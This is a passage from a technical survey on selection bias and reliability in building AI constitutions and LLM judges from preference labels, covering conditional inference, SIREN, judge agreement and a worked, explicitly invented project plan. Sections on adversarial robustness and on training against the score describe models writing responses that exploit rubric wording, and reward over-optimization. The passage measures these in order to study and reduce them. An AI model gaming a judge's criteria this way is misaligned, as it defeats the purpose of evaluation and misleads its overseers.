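| 15 | 0.021 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 17 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

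The same reasoning produces confidence intervals. For a score of 14, the ordinary exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%, and the conditional one from 5% to 88%. The conditional interval's lower end is so low because a score just above the cutoff carries almost no information once we know that the principle passed. A principle with 5% true agreement would hardly ever reach 13, but if it did, it would almost certainly score exactly 13, and we could not easily distinguish it from a better principle that also barely passed. At 16, the conditional interval is 45% to 94%, much closer to the ordinary 56% to 94%. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this type can be infinitely wide on average.

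The conditional p-value corrects for the cutoff but not for the number of principles that pass it. Among 100 independent principles that match the labels only by chance, about 13 pass, and there is a 45% chance that at least one scores 16 or more. To limit the risk of any false finding among 13 survivors to 5%, a team would have to divide the 5% by 13, so a principle would need 18 of 20. A Bonferroni correction over all 100 original candidates also requires 18, so conditioning gains nothing in this example. In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) prove more generally that methods that test the full set of hypotheses directly are always at least as powerful as methods that first select and then condition. The main remaining reason to condition, given by Neufeld and colleagues, is to have a guarantee for the particular choice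 made.

#### Using part of the information twice

Data carving is a compromise between splitting and conditioning. Developers select a principle on one part of the data, then test it on all of the data, conditioning on its having met the selection cutoff in the first part. Suppose the cutoff is 13 of 20 pairs, and a principle is right on 16 of the first 20 and 13 of another 20. Splitting uses only the second score and gives a p-value of 0.13. Carving gives 0.023, the probability that random guessing would be right on at least 29 of all 40 pairs, given that it was right on at least 13 of the first 20. If the first score had been only 13, carving would have given 0.22, a weaker result than splitting. Fithian and colleagues show that carving is more powerful than splitting on average.

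Another option is to add random noise to the scores before selecting. A score of 14 is then no longer right at a sharp cutoff, so knowing that the principle passed uses up less of the information in its score. *Exact Selective Inference with Randomization* (2022) reports narrower intervals from this approach than from two forms of data splitting, and Neufeld and colleagues report that even a very small amount of noise shortens the intervals drastically. However, two teams with the same data may select different principles.

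### Inference on winners

Many pipelines rank principles instead of using a fixed cutoff, so the score a principle had to beat depends on the other principles' scores. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) covers this case. Its example is a government that tries several programmes in a randomized trial, adopts the one with the best result and wants to know its true effect.

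The conditional approach takes the runner-up's score as given. If the candidates' errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score is a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. For a winning principle that agrees with 70% of the labels on 200 pairs, the ordinary interval is 64% to 76%. The conditional interval is nearly the same, 63% to 76%, if the runner-up scored 60%, but it widens to 31% to 75% if the runner-up scored 69%.

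Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also offer a hybrid method that avoids such extremes. It starts from a very wide simultaneous interval and does the conditional calculation only within it. With ten candidates and a 99.5% simultaneous interval, the lower end of the interval in the example could not fall below about 59%. Principles scored on the same pairs usually have correlated errors, so a real application would also need to estimate the correlations.

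### Shrinkage and bootstrap corrections

Instead of widening the interval, developers can correct the score itself. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, uses the scores of the whole pool to work out how much luck a given score is likely to contain. If x is a principle's measured agreement, e its standard error and f the distribution of measured scores across the pool, the corrected value is

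x + e² × (slope of log f at x)

Above the middle of a bell-shaped pool, f falls as x rises, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. If the pool is exactly normal, the formula reduces to the regression to the mean described earlier. Efron's version is useful because it requires only the distribution of measured scores, which developers can see, not the distribution of true values.

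Shrinkage works well for narrow principles. In the earlier pool, true agreement averages 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a principle applies to only two labels and matches both, shrinkage reduces its measured agreement from 100% to about 56%. But the correction is right only on average over the pool, and only if the candidates resemble draws from one population. It also requires the scores of the principles that the developers dropped. It is least reliable for extreme scores, which always include the winner's, because there are few of them from which to estimate the slope.

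Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias by resampling, without assuming a common population. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. They repeatedly draw about 270 tasks with replacement, find the model that does best on the drawn tasks, and measure how much higher it scores on them than on all 500. The average excess, scaled down to 500 tasks, is the correction. With samples of the full 500, the method would be unreliable for models that are nearly tied. Errors may be correlated across models, but the tasks must be independent.

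This correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A team could apply the method to a pool of principles if it had saved every candidate's vote on every pair. But the method treats the pool as fixed, so it would not correct for any fitting that happened while a model was writing the principles.

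### SIREN and the performance of a selection rule

All the methods so far evaluate the selected principle. One can also evaluate a selection procedure by how good its results are on average. A team about to use a particular constitution wants to know its agreement with preference labels on new pairs. Someone comparing two methods of writing constitutions wants to know how good each method's constitutions usually are, since a single constitution could be unusually good or bad by chance.

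Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, take the second view. The quantity they care about is the expected performance on new data if someone reran the whole search with a given budget and used whatever came out. Their method, SIREN, estimates something narrower, because it begins after the search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of K candidates that the search produced.
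2. Take a separate pool of test items that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights. Candidate k, with score sₖ, gets a weight proportional to exp(sₖ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best scores.
4. Score the candidates on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
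6. Calculate how much each item influenced the final number, both directly through the scores in step 4 and indirectly through the weights in step 3. Then multiply these influences by random numbers 2,000 times to see how much the result would vary with other items. This is a form of the bootstrap, and it gives the confidence interval without repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues use smooth weights instead of picking a single winner because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner when two candidates are nearly tied, and the calculation in step 6 doesn't account for this variation. In simulations with two candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when each split picked one winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. Coverage with smooth weights was similar in other simulations with 100 to 2,000 items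 and up to ten candidates.

They also simulated two systems of identical quality, one that tried 50 candidates and one that tried three. Reporting each system's best score on 500 items overstated the first system's quality by 4.0 points and the second's by about 1.5, and the first scored higher 94% of the time. The average error of SIREN's estimate never exceeded 0.4 points.

#### Results on MMLU-Pro

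For a test with real models, Zhang and colleagues used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They searched for better prompts for 11 open-weight models with two search methods, random search and the DSPy optimizer MIPROv2, and four budgets. That made 176 combinations. The search used 100 questions per subject, and more than 1,000 others served for evaluation. The table shows how far three ways of reporting the result were from a reference value, averaged over models and budgets:

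| Subject and search method | Best score on all evaluation questions | Best prompt on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN also matched the reference on whether the search had improved on the default prompt, compared with 109 for the best score.

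These figures make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule. In these experiments τ was 1 and scores lay between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten prompts scores 70% and the other nine score 60%, the best gets a weight of 10.9%, and the rule's expected score is about 61%. A team that used only the best prompt would do much better. In the middle column, each prompt is scored only on questions that were not used to choose it in the same split. Those scores were still about one point above the reference on average, so more than half of the apparent 1.9-point bias of the best score seems to come from comparing it with a different rule.

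The model Yi-1.5's results on mathematics show how this can affect a decision. With the second-smallest search budget, its default prompt scored 19.6% and SIREN's estimate after the search was 19.3%, so the search looks useless. But the prompt that scored best on one half of the questions scored 21.1% on the other half, so a team that used only the best prompt would probably have gained something. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target instead, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 combinations.

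SIREN's guarantees cover the frozen shortlist and the chosen weighting rule, given the search that was run. They do not extend to what another run of the search would find, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Because the method needs evaluation items that the search did not use, it is a form of data splitting. Developers who have such items and want to use one constitution can measure that constitution on them directly. SIREN is more useful for comparing search methods, but only if τ is small enough for the weights to resemble the choice that people would make.

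### Testing a change to the winner

When testing whether a revision improves on the current version, the luck that helped the current version win can be useful, because it makes a false claim of improvement less likely. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study teams that choose the best of several models on a set of test items, train it further and want to know whether the new version is better. The measured gain is the new version's score minus the old one's. If the old version won partly by luck, its score is too high, so the measured gain understates the real one. Hu and Tang saw the same effect when instructions that had scored well by luck became hard to beat.

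Chen and Li prove separately that their test, the exact McNemar test, is valid, because an estimate that is too low on average does not guarantee this. If a revised constitution correctly judges 18 pairs that the old one got wrong, and gets 8 wrong that the old one judged correctly, the p-value is the chance of at least 18 heads in 26 fair coin flips, or 0.038. Under their theorem, a revision with no real benefit passes at most 5% of the time, whichever candidate won and however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated.

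Reusing the old items saves work because the old version's results on them already exist. With a budget of 256 new evaluations, a team can compare the two versions on 256 old items but only 128 fresh ones. In the experiments, which mixed helpful and harmful updates, using the test led to higher accuracy than always updating, by 1.9 points on one task and 16.8 on the other. It also led to higher accuracy than never updating, by 4.5 and 5.4 points respectively. It did not prove more accurate than using a test on fresh items with the same budget. The larger sample helps, but the old version's lucky results on the old items also hide some real improvements.

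The theorem holds only if the team fixed the revision for every candidate before seeing any results on the test items. For example, the team could plan to add the same three safety principles to whichever of eight constitutions wins. The theorem does not cover reading the winner's mistakes on the test items and then rewriting its principles, which is how ICAI+ and AutoRubric-T2I revise theirs. Chen and Li give an example in which the test fails because the revision depended on the test items.

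### When a language model proposes the principles

Conditioning on selection requires knowing which data would have led to the same choice. These data are easy to describe for a cutoff of 13 out of 20, and researchers have worked them out for some standard statistical procedures, using much more mathematics. Neufeld and colleagues note that each new selection procedure needs its own derivation, and that an informal, unrecorded search is unlikely to be suitable.

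No one can derive the selection event for a principle from a pipeline such as Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model writes the principles and the algorithm discards some of them at random. Developers would need to know whether the principle would still have appeared and survived under other labels, and 65 pairs have about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of labels. Simulation, in which developers change some labels and rerun the pipeline many times, wouldn't solve the problem, because each run takes thousands of model calls and the model would rarely produce the same wording twice. Developers would have to decide when two differently worded principles count as the same one, and the result would depend on that decision.

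Simultaneous intervals have a similar problem, because nobody can list all the principles that the model might have written. Goeman and Solari's theorem covers infinite or implicitly defined sets of hypotheses, but it shows only that a method at least as powerful as splitting exists. It does not give a procedure that a team building a constitution could run. The PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier allow for text written after someone has seen the labels, but their margins are too wide for most lists of principles.

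Selection is easier to account for when the model proposes principles from one set of pairs and a fixed rule filters them on a second set, because the second set then affects the result only through the rule. The p-values in the table above are valid on the second set in this case. They would not be valid for a principle that the model wrote after reading those same 20 pairs, even if the filter were identical. The calculation is also wrong if the developers lower the cutoff because too few principles passed, or keep a failed one that they like, because either choice changes the selection event.

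Most teams revise more freely than this, so splitting the data or collecting fresh labels is usually better. Both allow any amount of rewriting, by people or models, as long as it stops before the final measurement. Unlike a split, fresh labels leave all the old pairs available for writing and selecting principles, and ensure that no model has seen the test labels in its training data. Measuring agreement of 70% to within 4 points takes about 500 independent pairs, or about 5,000 for a single principle with 10% coverage.

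## What agreement with fresh labels still cannot show

Suppose a team stops revising its constitution, collects several thousand fresh labeled pairs and finds that its judge agrees with 66% of the labels. Selection no longer inflates this number, so it is a fair estimate of how often the judge will match new labels from the same source. But the team still doesn't know why people chose as they did, how much the constitution contributed to the agreement, or what would happen if a model were trained with the judge's verdicts as its reward.

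### Different principles, same score

Clifford and colleagues built two constitutions from PRISM, one with DeepSeek v3.1 and one with GPT-4o-mini. The two agreed with 65.7% and 66.0% of the labels on 400 test pairs, a difference of about one pair. Yet their first ten principles have none in common. The DeepSeek constitution favours responses that express understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character. The GPT-4o-mini constitution favours practical cash-flow advice and responses that don't mention earlier recipe failures.

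Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores matched, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. Each model also judged with its own constitution, and a model that mostly ignored its constitution would have scored about the same with any other.

The comparison of greedy search with simple ranking avoids the second problem because both methods chose from the same pool. In one AlpacaEval run, the two methods' first ten principles had only three in common. On average, the methods reached similar agreement on test pairs, even under majority voting, where no judge could make up for a poor list.

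Many lists of principles can fit the same labels because different principles often favor the same response. For example, longer responses tend to contain more steps and examples, so a principle that rewards length will often agree with one that rewards detailed steps. If two principles favor the same response on 95% of pairs, their agreement with the labels can differ by at most 5 percentage points, even if they mean different things. Adding pairs from the same source helps only slowly, because just one in twenty distinguishes the two principles. A team that wants to know the reason for a preference needs pairs that separate the possible reasons, such as a short answer with detailed steps against a long one without them.

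### The judge's share of the score

In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, the language-model judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of test pairs. At that rate, they would disagree on 266 out of 1,000 pairs, with the judge right on about 152 of those and the vote on about 114.

With the ICAI+ principles, the two executors agreed with the preference labels almost equally often but gave the same decision on only 78.4% of pairs. Changing the executor could therefore reverse about a fifth of the decisions with almost no effect on agreement with the labels.

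Some executors cannot easily reproduce the results of others. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 16,384 leaves to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly, whereas 59 are enough to check the principles in order of priority. A small tree will therefore tend to use only a few of the principles.

In *PReMISE*, a study of reusable lists of judging criteria, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement comes from the judge itself. They tested seven lists on four preference data sets, with 3,000 fresh pairs from each. These are the average results when the judge gave a verdict directly:

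| Judge | Agreement without a list | Agreement with the seven lists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2–68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9–70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6–67.0% |

Even the best list of principles for each judge raised agreement by less than one point, about the size of the sampling error. Nearly all of the agreement came from the judge's own preferences. A constitution's agreement score therefore means little unless the team also reports the same judge's score without it.

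### The same words in another model

A constitution is written in ordinary English, but how it is applied depends partly on which model applies it. Clifford and colleagues tested this with 60 principles, ten from each of six models. When two different models both found a principle applicable to a pair, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model voted twice.

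Most of the disagreement between models may come from each model's own inconsistency. Two different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes on average, but one model disagreed with itself on 19.5%, which leaves about 8 points for real differences in interpretation. Agreement also depended on which models were compared. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o voted the same way 79.9% of the time, almost as often as one model matches itself, while GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, and each of the five others agreed only 65–67% of the time. Without GPT-5.4-nano, average agreement rises to about 75%.

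ICAI+ hardly helped. Its principles raised the share of matching votes between models to 73.0%, but lowered how often the models agreed on whether a principle applied, from 82.8% to 80.9%. Principles with exceptions are more precise, but they give a model more to interpret. A team that replaces its judge, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the old model, should measure agreement again even if the constitution has not changed.

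### Mistakes and habits in the labels

Random mistakes in labels do limited harm. If annotators mark the wrong response in a share e of pairs, regardless of what the responses contain, a principle that picks the better response with probability a will have a measured agreement of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a principle that is right 80% of the time agrees with 68% of them, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees with 56%. The better principle still scores higher, and more labels make the difference easier to see.

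Systematic mistakes can reverse the order. Take an invented set of pairs in which exactly one response contains a factual error. Annotators check the facts in 30% of pairs and choose correctly. In the other 70% they choose the more assertive response, and the response with the error is the more assertive one in 80% of all pairs. The two relevant principles would then score as follows:

- "Select the more accurate response" agrees with 30% + 70% × 20% = 44% of the labels.
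- "Select the more assertive response" agrees with 70% + 30% × 20% = 76% of the labels.

A filter that requires at least 55% agreement would drop the first principle and keep the second. Fresh labels from the same annotators would confirm both decisions, and a larger sample would confirm them more firmly.

It is often hard to tell whether an unusual label is a mistake. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied choices that programmers made in their own work, in code completion, code editing and chat. For 30 pairs of each kind, they also asked other people to choose. The annotators' majority choice matched the programmer's in 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chats, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Some of the mismatches may be careless choices, but the programmers also knew things about their projects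 that the annotators did not.

Mittal and colleagues then compared programmers with 13 automatic judges. They scored each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling, and used regression to estimate how much weight programmers and judges gave to each quality. The weights differed significantly for eight qualities. In chat, judges gave more weight than programmers to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the problem. In completions, judges gave more weight to working logic and less to clarity.

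Selecting principles by these labels would move a judge toward the weights programmers give to qualities such as clarity and logic. That is probably right for clarity, since programmers know what they find clear in their own files. It may be wrong for logic if they accept completions without noticing bugs. Mittal and colleagues don't treat their list of qualities as a definition of good code, so their results cannot show whether the judge or the programmers weigh them correctly.

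### Principles that are easy to satisfy

A principle can predict ordinary preferences well and still reward responses that follow its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a principle favouring well-supported claims will usually pick the better answer, but a response can look well supported when it isn't. Few ordinary preference pairs contain a response written to exploit a particular principle, so agreement on those pairs cannot measure how easily the principle can be exploited.

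Roy and colleagues therefore audit a list of criteria in four ways:

1. Structural adequacy: three models check each criterion for five properties, such as whether it measures a single behaviour and has a clear scope.
2. Reliability: the audit measures whether different judges give similar scores, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
3. Preference fit: the audit measures how often the criteria apply, how many distinct qualities they capture, and how well a judge using them predicts fresh labels.
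4. Adversarial robustness: one model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores them, and another model checks the ones with high scores. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and, according to the checking model, violate the purpose.

They applied the audit to their own lists and to five other sources. Earlier sections discussed three of these: Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and AutoRule. CritiQ also derives criteria from human preferences, while AgentEval writes them from a task description, without preference labels. Krippendorff's alpha measures consistency between judges, with 1 meaning perfect consistency and 0 meaning no more than expected by chance.

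| Source of the list | Structure (out of 5) | Consistency between judges | Fool rate | Agreement with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, original list | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
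| PReMISE, selected for agreement | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, rewritten against exploits | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source led on every measure. The five outside sources differ by at most 1.2 points in agreement with labels, but their fool rates range from 30% to 52%. AgentEval used no labels but predicted them about as well as the others. Auto-Rubric's low fool rate is weaker evidence of robustness because its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in the data set where Roy and colleagues measured coverage, so the attacking model had little to exploit.

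#### Two repairs

The first repair keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response scores higher often enough, measured on the same pairs used to make the list of criteria. On fresh pairs, this raised the judges' average agreement with the preference labels from 65.0% to 68.6%. A pooled analysis estimates the gain at 2.8 points, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.6.

The gain is real, but it mostly undid damage from the original list. DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer in one of the two prompt formats when it had no list. Excluding that combination, the judges' agreement averaged 68.7% without a list, 65.1% with the original list and 68.5% after selection. Much of the improvement also came from UltraFeedback, a data set that a language model labelled rather than people. When DeepSeek-V3 gave direct verdicts, its agreement rose by 9.3 points on UltraFeedback and by 1.0 to 1.8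 points on the three other data sets.

In the second repair, a model reviews cases in which a criterion misled the judge and edits the criterion, for instance by stating when it applies or by capping the score if a basic requirement is not met. Roy and colleagues kept an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on development data without making judges less consistent. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the consistency condition, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488.

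Agreement with the labels hardly changed in either version, so a team tracking only agreement would have had no reason to make these edits.

The fool rates are rough estimates. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses, 22 of which the checking model had flagged as exploits. By majority vote, they confirmed 16 of the 22 and found three exploits the model missed. A stronger attacker might also succeed more often.

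### Errors that no criterion mentions

A response can also score well without any attempt to exploit the rubric, because its one serious error falls outside every criterion. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on three medical benchmarks in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took a model's answers and had another model insert a single error into a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

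The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, whose rubrics clinicians wrote, the original had a 59.9% win rate against the altered version, counting ties as half a win. Chance would give 50%. The original won most comparisons for only three of the thirteen types of error.

Twelve clinical reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the altered responses. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the reviewers agreed about most and the rubrics caught least often.

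Rubrics worked best when they included the relevant fact. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues took very detailed rubrics and removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer's win rate fell from 79.2% to 66.2%, again counting ties as half, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. This is a problem for constitutions because their principles have to apply to many prompts and so cannot include details such as the right dose of a particular drug. With a principle such as "select the more accurate response", the judge has to find the error using its own knowledge.

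Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each known type of error, caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second, searching for evidence on each claim, caught about 78% of inserted errors in pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

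The study shows a weakness that preference labels would rarely expose, since two ordinary responses almost never differ only in a single number. It does not show how often real answers contain errors that rubrics miss, because the errors it tested were inserted on purpose.

### Training against the score

Training a model against a judge's score can turn a rare weakness into a common one. In the best-known study of this, published in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, so they could track true quality while optimizing against an imperfect reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell.

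Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which errors in a reward model cause the most damage. Under the standard objective for RLHF, the fully trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the response's reward and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. A smaller β means stronger optimization. Because the reward is in an exponent, the highest-scoring responses soon dominate, so mistakes in ranking them matter far more than mistakes among poor responses.

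Agreement counts a mistake between two good responses the same as a mistake between two bad ones. Using the same assumptions as Zhang and colleagues, suppose that the starting model's responses are spread evenly in true quality from worst to best. One reward model reverses the order within the better half but makes no other mistakes, while another reverses the order only within the worse half. Each gets a pair wrong only when both responses fall in its reversed half, which happens a quarter of the time, so both have 75% agreement.

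Optimizing strongly against the second reward model leads to the best responses. Optimizing against the first raises the trained model's chance of beating a response from the starting model to about 63%, then lowers it back toward 50%, because the response with the highest reward is only of median quality. Real reward models fail in less clear-cut ways, but ordinary preference data may contain few comparisons between two excellent responses, and those comparisons matter most in training. This may be one reason reward models with quite different scores on RewardBench 2 led to similar results in RLHF.

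Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing among strong responses. For each prompt, their method scores a set of responses with the current rubric, asks GPT-4.1 to add criteria that distinguish the two best, and repeats. They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared the result with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, the model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. This rose to 26.5% with rubrics refined on one pair of strong responses and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs. They also report that the refined rubrics substantially reduced over-optimization in longer training runs.

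GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, which resembles that of Gao and colleagues, to rule out a mismatch between the rewards and the final judge. It cannot show that people would prefer the results. The rise from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, which uses clinicians' rubrics, is more independent evidence of improvement, although those rubrics can miss serious errors.

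### When agreement with labels is enough

If a judge's only job is to predict what people will choose, agreement with fresh choices is still the most direct test. The other checks rely heavily on models to assess whether a criterion is clear or a response is an exploit, and they can miss a basic failure that shows up only when judges are tested against labels. The original PReMISE list passed more than four of the five structural checks on average, yet judges predicted labels less well with it than with no list.

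Labels from the intended users are especially useful. Mittal and colleagues found that judges' results on established benchmarks were a poor indicator of how well the judges predicted programmers' choices. The best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance, even on verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

Agreement is therefore enough for forecasting which of two chatbot versions a known group of users will prefer, or for deciding which pairs to send to human reviewers first. This assumes that the responses resemble those in the fresh pairs, the executor stays the same, and nobody trains a model on the judge's scores. If a team does train on them, it also needs people to compare the trained model's responses with those from before training. A judge that has to catch factual errors needs a test with known errors, graded by people who can recognize them.

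Agreement with preference labels is the wrong standard for some principles. Roy and colleagues exclude safety limits from their method's scope, along with other rules that should override preferences. A rule against giving dangerous help matters most when the user would prefer to get that help, so applying the rule correctly may produce a judgment that contradicts the user's label.

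## A worked plan for building and reporting a constitution

A team can prevent much of the overstatement described so far by deciding, before it writes any principles, which preference pairs it will use for proposing, selecting and final testing. The project in this section and its results are invented. The team runs an assistant that answers household questions, such as how to remove a wine stain. It has 3,000 labelled pairs, two for each of 1,500 prompts. It wants to publish a constitution for a language-model judge and report how often the judge agrees with the labels on new pairs.

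### Splitting by prompt

The team assigns whole prompts to the three sets, so both pairs on a prompt stay together. If it split the data by pair and put 900 pairs in the test set, about 630 of them would have a partner in another set. A model that read one wine stain pair might propose "select the response that starts with blotting". If the other pair has the same winner, the principle would match that label too, although it would rarely apply to a new prompt. Clifford and colleagues found principles about equally narrow topics, such as one favouring more detailed cleaning steps.

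Prompts can also repeat when a team combines data sets. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reserved 24,806 pairs from public preference data for a final check, then excluded 2,245 of them (9%) because their prompts also appeared in the other splits.

Leaks between training and test data can greatly inflate a classifier's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which used a small classifier to predict people's preferences from a language model's internal states. The earlier version turned each pair into two mirror-image rows and split the data by row, so the test set contained reversed copies of training rows. Measured accuracy was 84.5%. It fell to 61.5% when the data was split by pair and long conversations were shortened in a different way. Kirin recommends counting the units that appear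 on both sides of a split and requiring the count to be zero. For the household team, the unit is the prompt. If the team wanted to make claims about new users, it would also have to keep all of each user's prompts on the same side of the split.

Error bars depend on the same unit. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health studies with 8 to 30 records per participant. When there was no real effect, a test that treated the records as independent still detected an effect in 70–80% of the studies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this error by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

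### Dividing the labels

| Set | Prompts | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | 300 | 600 | The model reads these pairs to write and revise principles |
| Selection | 750 | 1,500 | The team counts votes to keep or drop principles, but no writer reads the pairs |
| Test | 450 | 900 | The team measures the finished constitution once |

The size of the test set follows from the precision the team wants. For a 95% margin of 3 points at 70% agreement, it needs

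n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 900 pairs

A margin of 2 points would take about 2,000 pairs, or two thirds of all the labels. The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the judge's results on pairs that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the margin for 900 pairs grows from 3.0 to 3.3 points.

Without a test set, the team could have selected principles on 2,400 pairs instead of 1,500. In the earlier example, 100 candidates had true agreement averaging 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each applies to a fifth of the pairs, the best-scoring principle would have an expected true agreement of 66.4% with 2,400 selection pairs and 65.9% with 1,500, so setting aside a test set lowers expected agreement by about half a point. Without one, the team could report only the winner's selection score, which would average 68.8%, or 2.4 points too high.

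### Proposing and selecting principles

The team writes down its selection rule before counting any votes. A principle must apply to at least 10% of the selection pairs and agree with at least 55% of the labels on those pairs. Of the principles that pass, the team keeps the 20 with the highest number of correct votes minus incorrect votes.

A model writes 400 principles from the proposing pairs, and clustering reduces them to 100. On the selection set, 17 pass. For the principles that narrowly failed, the model reviews their mistakes on the proposing pairs and writes 40 new versions, of which 9 pass. The team keeps the best 20 of the 26 that passed. The team has now used the selection set twice, and the only information the model has received from it is which principles nearly passed.

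The team shows the judge every pair in both orders, because its verdict may depend on which response comes first. Kirin found an extreme case in a small trained evaluator, which picked the preferred response 94.9% of the time when that response came first and 19.2% when it came second. If the two verdicts disagree, the team counts the pair as half a match.

### Shuffling the labels

The team runs a permutation check to find out how many principles would pass if the labels meant nothing. For each prompt it flips a coin, and on tails it swaps the winner and loser in both pairs. It then reruns the whole pipeline, including proposal and revision, on the proposing and selection sets. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) takes the same approach in a different kind of experiment. It gives all items in a group the same relabelling and repeats any tuning within each permutation.

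A rough calculation gives the expected result. Suppose 84 of the 140 tested principles meet the coverage minimum and each applies to 300 pairs. Each then has about a 5% chance of reaching 55% agreement by luck, so about four should pass, with an average agreement of 56%. In the invented project, between 0 and 9 principles pass in each of 19 shuffled runs, compared with 26 for the real labels. The p-value is

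p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

or 1/20 = 0.05. With 99 shuffled runs it could be as low as 0.01.

A shuffled-label check can mislead if it repeats only part of the pipeline. In simulations with no real effect, Alve chose the best of eight candidate methods and then tested it on shuffled labels. The test wrongly found an effect in 24% of cases when it kept the winning method fixed, and in 4% when it repeated the search for each shuffle. Both figures are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulated studies. For constitutions, repeating the proposal step matters most when the pipeline proposes and selects principles on the same pairs, since a model can find an explanation even for random labels.

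The shuffled runs can also expose leaks. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reproducing published models, points out that a model that scores well above chance after its training labels are shuffled may have benefited from leakage or a procedural error. In the household project, the candidates should average 50% agreement on the selection pairs in shuffled runs, before any filtering. If the team had split by pair, both wine stain labels would flip together, and principles about blotting would push the average above 50%.

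#### What the check tests

The null hypothesis is that the labels have nothing to do with what the responses contain. Rejecting it shows that the pipeline found something real in the labels, but leaves several questions open:

- It doesn't show which principles are real. Up to about four of the 26 could have passed by luck.
- It doesn't show why a principle works.
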